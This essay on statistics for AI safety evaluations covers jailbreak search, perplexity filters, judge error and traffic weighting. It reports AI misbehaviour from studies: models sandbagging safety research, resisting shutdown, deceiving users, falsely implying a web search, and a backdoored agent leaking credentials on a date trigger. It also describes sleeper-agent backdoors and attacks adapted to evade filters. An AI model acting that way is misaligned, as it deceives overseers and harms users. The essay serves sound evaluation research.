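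Fixed cells partly solve the problem, because a search over a 10 × 10 grid can't get a count above 100, however many ways it rewords a prompt. It can still fill the cells with near-copies, as the test without the filter showed. The filter compares a prompt only with the one it came from, so two prompts in distant cells may still resemble each other. Fixed cells also can't count a new kind of attack separately, because it has no cell of its own.

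Another solution is to measure diversity with a metric that the search isn't rewarded for. In the jailbreak experiment by Beutel and colleagues, the attacker rewarded for overall difference scored highest of the trained attackers on overall diversity, and the one rewarded for style scored highest on style. They rightly present this as evidence that the training worked, but it also makes either score weak evidence of how varied the attacks really are. An assessment by a separate judge or a human reader is more convincing, provided the developers don't keep adjusting the search until it scores well with that judge.

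### Audits of other behaviours

Automated search can also look for failures that no user is trying to cause. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tested model's environment. The auditor starts from a short written scenario, follows up on promising responses, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user.

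Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenarios. Five auditors each ran every scenario once, and five judges scored every transcript, which gave 2,775 scores per model. These scores came from at most 111 distinct contexts, so a standard error that treated them as independent would be too small. Many of the scenarios also weren't designed to cause the behaviour being scored. Anthropic therefore considers the scores informative mainly for comparing models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored half as high as earlier Claude models for cooperating with misuse.

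Petri is most useful for finding behaviours to test properly. From transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers identified four factors that seemed to make it report its employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. They then tested several models while deliberately varying these factors. Three factors had substantial effects: how independently the model was acting, whether the leadership was involved, and whether there was any real wrongdoing. The fourth, dramatic hints that something must stay secret, affected only Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, so part of the pattern in the original transcripts didn't generalise to the other models.

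Anthropic released a second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), for measuring how common a known behaviour is. It starts from a description of the behaviour, has a model write many scenarios that might bring it out, and runs all of them. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share that score at least 7. If every conversation uses a different scenario, this rate is the context coverage with one trial per context.

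Bloom tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown, with three sets of 100 conversations each. In smaller sets of 50 scenarios, ordinary Claude models did deliberately poor work on safety research in 14% (standard error about 5 percentage points) and showed worrying emotional bonding with the user in 40% (about 7 points), according to Bloom's automatic reports. A language model wrote these reports, so they are weaker evidence than the individual scores.

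Bloom has a setting for how varied the scenarios should be. At 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten basic scenarios in five versions each, so it could count as 10 contexts or 50. Gupta and colleagues had another judge rate the sets' diversity without access to the setting's value, and the ratings closely followed the setting. This suggests the judge can detect a repetitive set, but not that a varied set resembles what users do.

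They also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some consistently caused the behaviour and some consistently didn't, while those with middling average scores varied most between runs. Versions of the same scenario followed a similar pattern. This is partly a result of using a 1-to-10 scale, because an average can be close to 1 or 10 only if nearly all the scores are close to it too.

The measured rate also depends on the model that conducts the test. In one experiment, four models ran the same scenarios on a Claude model instructed to become more and more cheerful. GPT-5's conversations showed a gap of only about one point between that model and the ordinary one, compared with about six for the other testers. When the test measured a model's tendency to favour itself in judgments, the rate usually fell in longer conversations because the model could take back a biased first answer. Repeated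 sets of scenarios made with the same instructions usually gave similar rates, but this shows only that the rate is stable for scenarios from that source.

Generated scenarios can share features that a list of their topics doesn't show. The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in messages from Petri's simulated users as in real users' chats. A model might recognise such messages as a test in all 111 scenarios and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes a later version with an add-on that imitates real deployment conditions. These improvements matter beyond research because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

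### Prompts that could occur as ordinary text

Search programs can also find strings that no ordinary user would type. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues exclude such strings by counting a prompt as a jailbreak only if it is reasonably likely to occur as text (*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, 2024; presented at ICML 2025). They estimate that likelihood with a bigram model built from a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, books, code and other text.

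A program slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and uses the bigram probability P of each of the seven pairs inside it to compute the window's perplexity,

(Π 1 / P)^(1/7),

where Π means multiplying over the pairs. If every pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000. If one of the seven has a probability of 1 in a billion instead, the perplexity rises to about 7,200, and if two do, it rises to about 52,000. The limit is 38,276, so a window with one such pair passes and a window with two fails. Boreiko and colleagues chose this limit because 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

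One study tested five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped nearly all successes by the original versions of GCG and PRS, a random-search attack. The study then changed all five attacks to search only for prompts that pass the filter.

| Attack | Average success without the filter | Average success after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
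| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter blocked almost all of the original GCG and PRS attacks, but the search found other prompts that worked nearly as often as those attacks had without the filter. Testing only the original attacks would therefore have overstated the filter's effect. A stricter limit, which would reject one in twenty ordinary texts, kept PRS's success rate mostly below 25% on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting each attack and reported the best, so the luck described above may have raised the adapted scores slightly.

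The bigram model was built from mostly English text, which also affects what the filter treats as ordinary. The filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, 29% of their German translations and 69% of their Finnish translations. Real users write in German and Finnish, so the filter excludes some prompts that a developer should expect.

Boreiko and colleagues use an n-gram model to decide whether a single prompt looks enough like text. The model uses ordinary pair frequencies, with one added to every count, and doesn't count contexts as Kneser-Ney smoothing does. This test doesn't measure how many requests a prompt works on, which can be only one for a prompt that passes and hundreds for an unreadable string that fails.

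A tester could still use the filter to help define a coverage figure, by admitting only prompts that pass it and then counting the requests on which one method succeeds. The results above don't show whether any single string works on many requests, because GCG searched for a new string for each request.

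## When counting contexts misleads

A context count can mislead even when nobody has searched for prompts that work. In the example of failures A and B, the tester ran ten trials in each of the same 40 contexts for both failures, and counted six contexts for A and 28 for B. Whether B is the broader failure depends on how many hits a context needs before it counts.

### Chance hits and the choice of threshold

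B's hits are spread much as they would be if every context failed in 10% of trials. The last column of this table gives the average counts for that case.

| Hits a context needs, out of ten | Contexts for A | Contexts for B | Average if every context fails 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 28 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.1 |

B has the higher count if a context needs only one or two hits to be counted, and A does if it needs three or more. B's figures stay close to the last column throughout, so its count of 28 contexts adds little information beyond its 10% hit rate.

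More trials make the at-least-once count less informative. After 100 trials per context, B would have a hit in practically all 40 contexts. A model usually gives every possible reply some probability, so with enough trials the count for almost any failure approaches the total number of contexts. Ecologists have an equivalent figure, naive occupancy, which *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* defines as the number of sites with at least one detection. More visits bring that figure closer to the true number of occupied sites, because a bird species either lives at a site or doesn't. There is no comparable true number for a failure that has a small chance of occurring in every context.

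A threshold set as a share of trials avoids this problem. With a threshold of 20%, about 11 of the 40 contexts would reach two hits in ten trials by luck, but almost none would reach 20 in 100. With more trials, each context's measured hit rate gets closer to its true rate, so the count settles unless some contexts have true rates close to the threshold. Different readers need different thresholds, so it is best to publish the count at several, as in the table.

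The tester also has to decide how bad a reply must be to count as a hit. Many studies of misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile behaviour that the developer didn't intend, have a language model score each reply from 0 to 100 and count scores below a cutoff of 30 as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same replies with different judges and rules, including whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Comparisons can be less sensitive to the cutoff than the rates themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) compared 75 models before and after further training, using cutoffs from 20 to 40. Misalignment fell in at least 96% of them at every cutoff tested, but the average fall grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points as the cutoff rose.

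### A judge that is wrong 2% of the time

A judge's mistakes alone can produce a high context count. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless replies, the chance of at least one false hit in each context's ten trials is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The tester would then count about seven of 40 contexts as failing, more than A has. The hit rate would be off by only 2 percentage points but coverage by 18, because each false hit is likely to fall in a context that doesn't have one yet.

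| Trials per context | Contexts with at least one false hit | Contexts with at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |

When each context has ten trials, requiring two hits removes most of the false contexts. It would also remove the 18 contexts where B had a single hit, some or all of which may be real. With 100 trials per context, two hits are no longer enough, so the threshold has to rise with the number of trials.

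The 2% isn't pessimistic. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with human readers on 320 replies. The judge wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless replies. That rate is good by the usual standards, but over ten trials it would still mark about 10% of harmless contexts as failing.

Replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models, all of which an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. On a balanced set of replies that people found harmful and harmless, four other judges did little better than guessing on average. Using only flagged replies made the test unusually hard, so the result doesn't show that judges do this badly on ordinary replies. But a context is counted because of its flagged replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts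 per request, had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

That correction is too severe when a request has several flagged replies, because only one of them needs to be real. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people labeled 400 flagged replies. False hits often distorted the results for repeated sampling less than those for single replies, since most runs contained several harmful replies. The two results are compatible because the judge's errors can dominate when a model rarely fails, while real hits outnumber false ones in most contexts when it often fails.

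*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. The tester should then compare the number of flagged replies with the number expected from errors alone. If the grading wrongly flags 2% of refusals, 10,000 attempts on a request that the model always refuses would give about 200 flagged replies.

An analyst can also correct the coverage, using the earlier correction for single replies with error rates per context instead of per reply. Let F be the chance that a context without real failures gets at least one false hit, and D the chance that the judge flags at least one reply in a context with real failures. The estimate of the true coverage is then

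(measured coverage − F) / (D − F).

With the 2% judge, failure A would be counted in its six real contexts and about six false ones, giving a coverage of 30.5%. F is 18.3% and D is 100%, so the formula returns the correct 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of correction to ordinary rates, using human-labelled replies to estimate the judge's errors. Correcting coverage takes far more labels, because repeated trials magnify any uncertainty about the error rate. If the judge wrongly flags four of 200 harmless replies, its true error rate could be between about 0.5% and 5%, which would put F between 5% and 40%.

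For a small test, reading the hits takes less work than modelling. B has only 40 hits, so one person can read them all and drop any context that has no real hit. Reading also reveals when a judge repeatedly makes the same mistake on one subject, which a threshold of two hits would miss.

Ecologists who use software to recognise birds in recordings can't listen to every recording, so they model the software's errors. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* (Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues, 2025) uses the software's confidence scores to estimate how likely each detection is to be real, and also allows for missed birds. In simulations, this was mostly more accurate than discarding detections below a fixed score, which removes real ones too. On real recordings, the model fitted the data better but didn't predict the results of separate human surveys any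 better.

### Weighting contexts by traffic

A plain count gives every context the same weight, although some contexts have far more users than others. Let wᵢ be the share of a product's traffic that falls in context i. The traffic-weighted coverage is the sum of wᵢ over the contexts with at least one hit. If pᵢ is the chance of a hit in one trial in context i, the expected share of conversations that fail is

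Σ wᵢ × pᵢ.

Suppose failure C occurs only under one company's system prompt, which accounts for 40% of traffic, and failure D occurs in thirty framings that almost nobody uses.

| | Failure C | Failure D |
|---|---|---|
| Context count | 1 | 30 |
| Share of traffic in each of these contexts | 40% | 0.01% |
| Traffic-weighted coverage | 40% | 0.3% |
| Hit rate in these contexts | 1% | 100% |
| Failures per million conversations | 4,000 | 3,000 |

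D has thirty times C's context count but less than a hundredth of C's weighted coverage. Users would still see similar numbers of failures from each, so weighted coverage shouldn't replace the weighted hit rate.

A developer can estimate the weighted rate without listing any contexts, by sampling prompts from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with randomly chosen past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers later compared the predicted rates with the rates in actual use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

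When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay at the previous model's level. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

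For ordinary use, then, slightly outdated weights may do little harm, but attackers choose the context. Someone who wants failure D will use one of its thirty framings and succeed every time, however rare that framing is in past traffic. Their success depends on the highest hit rate in any context they can find, which is 100% for D and 1% for C. A framing's traffic can also grow once people hear about it. If one of D's framings rose from 0.01% to 1% of traffic, it would cause 10,000 failures per million conversations instead of 100. A developer needs the weighted rate for failures that users run into by accident, and the highest rate in any one context for failures that somebody wants.

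### Backdoors

Some failures are narrow by design. An attacker can tamper with a model's training data to plant a backdoor, which *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes as malicious behaviour that the model shows only under very specific conditions, such as when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until they encountered a trigger. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt, an example given in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). According to the survey, the behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the behaviour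 instead of losing it.

*SilentCall* (2026) applied the idea to a tool-using AI agent. When the system prompt gives a date in 2026, the agent also sends out login credentials, while the user sees the same reply as on any other date. A tester who ran thousands of tasks dated 2025 would count no failing contexts, but in 2026 every conversation with the current date in its system prompt would contain the trigger.

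Testing prompts close to the trigger may not help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with one exact marker string. The detection method found a group of similar phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour. In a second model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method found role-plays with archaic characters, which didn't set off the behaviour either. These results still helped narrow down what the trigger was, even though a count of the contexts that set off the behaviour would have been zero.

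If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A tester who finds even one failing context should therefore investigate it before dismissing it. They can keep the suspicious part of the prompt fixed and change everything else. A typical backdoor works with only one framing but with every request, so it fills one column of a table with requests as rows and framings as columns. An accidental failure will often disappear when the request changes. Testers should rate the severity of the behaviour separately, because a single context in which an agent gives away passwords may matter more than a hundred in which it flatters the user.

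### Emergent misalignment

A narrow cause can also produce a broad failure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Narrow fine-tuning can produce a very high context count. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) fine-tuned three models, each on a single subject, and gave each model 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each. Replies were misaligned 26.8% of the time after training on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sport. Counting each failing prompt as a separate weakness would suggest dozens of faults in each model, although each was fine-tuned on only one narrow subject.

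The models' internal activity also suggests a shared cause. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity, the "toxic persona", that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it pushed the original model towards misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal representations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions.

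A shared cause doesn't affect every question equally. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, harmlessness scores for individual questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's internal representation of a question before the fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores, so some questions seem more vulnerable from the start.

The failures can also take different forms. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. They measured each increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.2. They also asked the models the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues that most studies reuse. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate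 of 0.00 on those questions, but their discrimination had risen by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Rates on the questions correlated strongly with the overall size of the change (0.84), but a count over them can't show which behaviours changed.

Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that stopping training earlier usually avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended on seemingly minor features of the data, and that an apparent quick recovery was largely due to the length of the training replies. Some of the breadth may not come from harmful training data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences,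 and 5.88% of its coherent replies still counted as misaligned.

One might hope to count causes by checking which failures disappear together after a repair, as software testers do with patches. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how this can go wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the usual eight questions, with and without a reference to the sea or fish. These are the rates of misaligned answers for three of them:

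| Subject of the question | Ordinary version | Sea or fish version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| A dinner party with historical figures | 0% | 1.4% |
| Boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

Mixing in harmless data, one proposed repair for emergent misalignment, seems to have worked on the ordinary questions. If we judge by this repair, the ordinary and fishy versions are separate contexts with separate faults, yet the same poisonous recipes would be causing the failures in both. A better test of a common cause is to remove the suspected training data, retrain the model and see which failures disappear. Dubiński and colleagues made this kind of comparison with code. Models they trained on secure code instead of insecure code showed almost no misalignment, with or without cues.

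### Contexts without a test

If a tester finds no hits in 40 randomly sampled contexts, and the trials in each would have revealed any failure there, the true coverage is probably below about 7%. This limit applies only to the kinds of context that the sample could have included. The tester has no result for other kinds, and people can easily mistake that for a result of zero.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat data, then asked it the usual eight questions with and without a system prompt requesting answers formatted as code. Without the system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. With it, the rate was 25.0% for that mixture and 22.3% for one with only 20% insecure code. A report of "no failures on eight questions" would have been nearly accurate for the test without the system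 prompt, but would have missed the failures that appeared when it was added.

Large samples of real traffic have the same limit for rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Finding none in a million makes a rate above about three per million unlikely, but a rate of three per million would still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. New abilities, such as access to new tools, can also cause failures that no old conversation would trigger.

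The simplest fix is to publish the table with untested cells left blank instead of filled with zeros. In a table of Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot, for example, the 126 categories that the group didn't test should be blank. To fill the blanks, a developer who knows what was in the training data can start with prompts that resemble its riskier parts, as Dubiński and colleagues did with fish and code.

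### Which premise each case breaks

The argument for counting contexts assumed that hits in different contexts are closer to independent evidence than repeated hits in one context. This assumption does not hold for Failure B, because its hits seem to occur at random.

Judge errors break the more basic assumption that a hit is a real failure. False hits can be quite independent of one another, so they spread over many contexts, which makes the count more vulnerable to them.

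Counting contexts is reliable only if the tested contexts resemble those that arise in use. That assumption fails because users concentrate in a few contexts, attackers pick the ones that work, and a backdoor's trigger may be absent from the whole test. More trials in the same contexts can't fix any of these problems. Counting also estimates only how likely a failure is, and a rare failure, such as one set off by a backdoor, can still be the most harmful.

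Emergent misalignment violates the premise that contexts are divided according to the causes of the failure. Unlike in the other cases, the count can still help predict failures in new contexts. A model that gives misaligned answers to many unrelated questions will probably give one to the next question too, even if all the failures come from one set of bad examples. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of failing questions as the number of things to fix.
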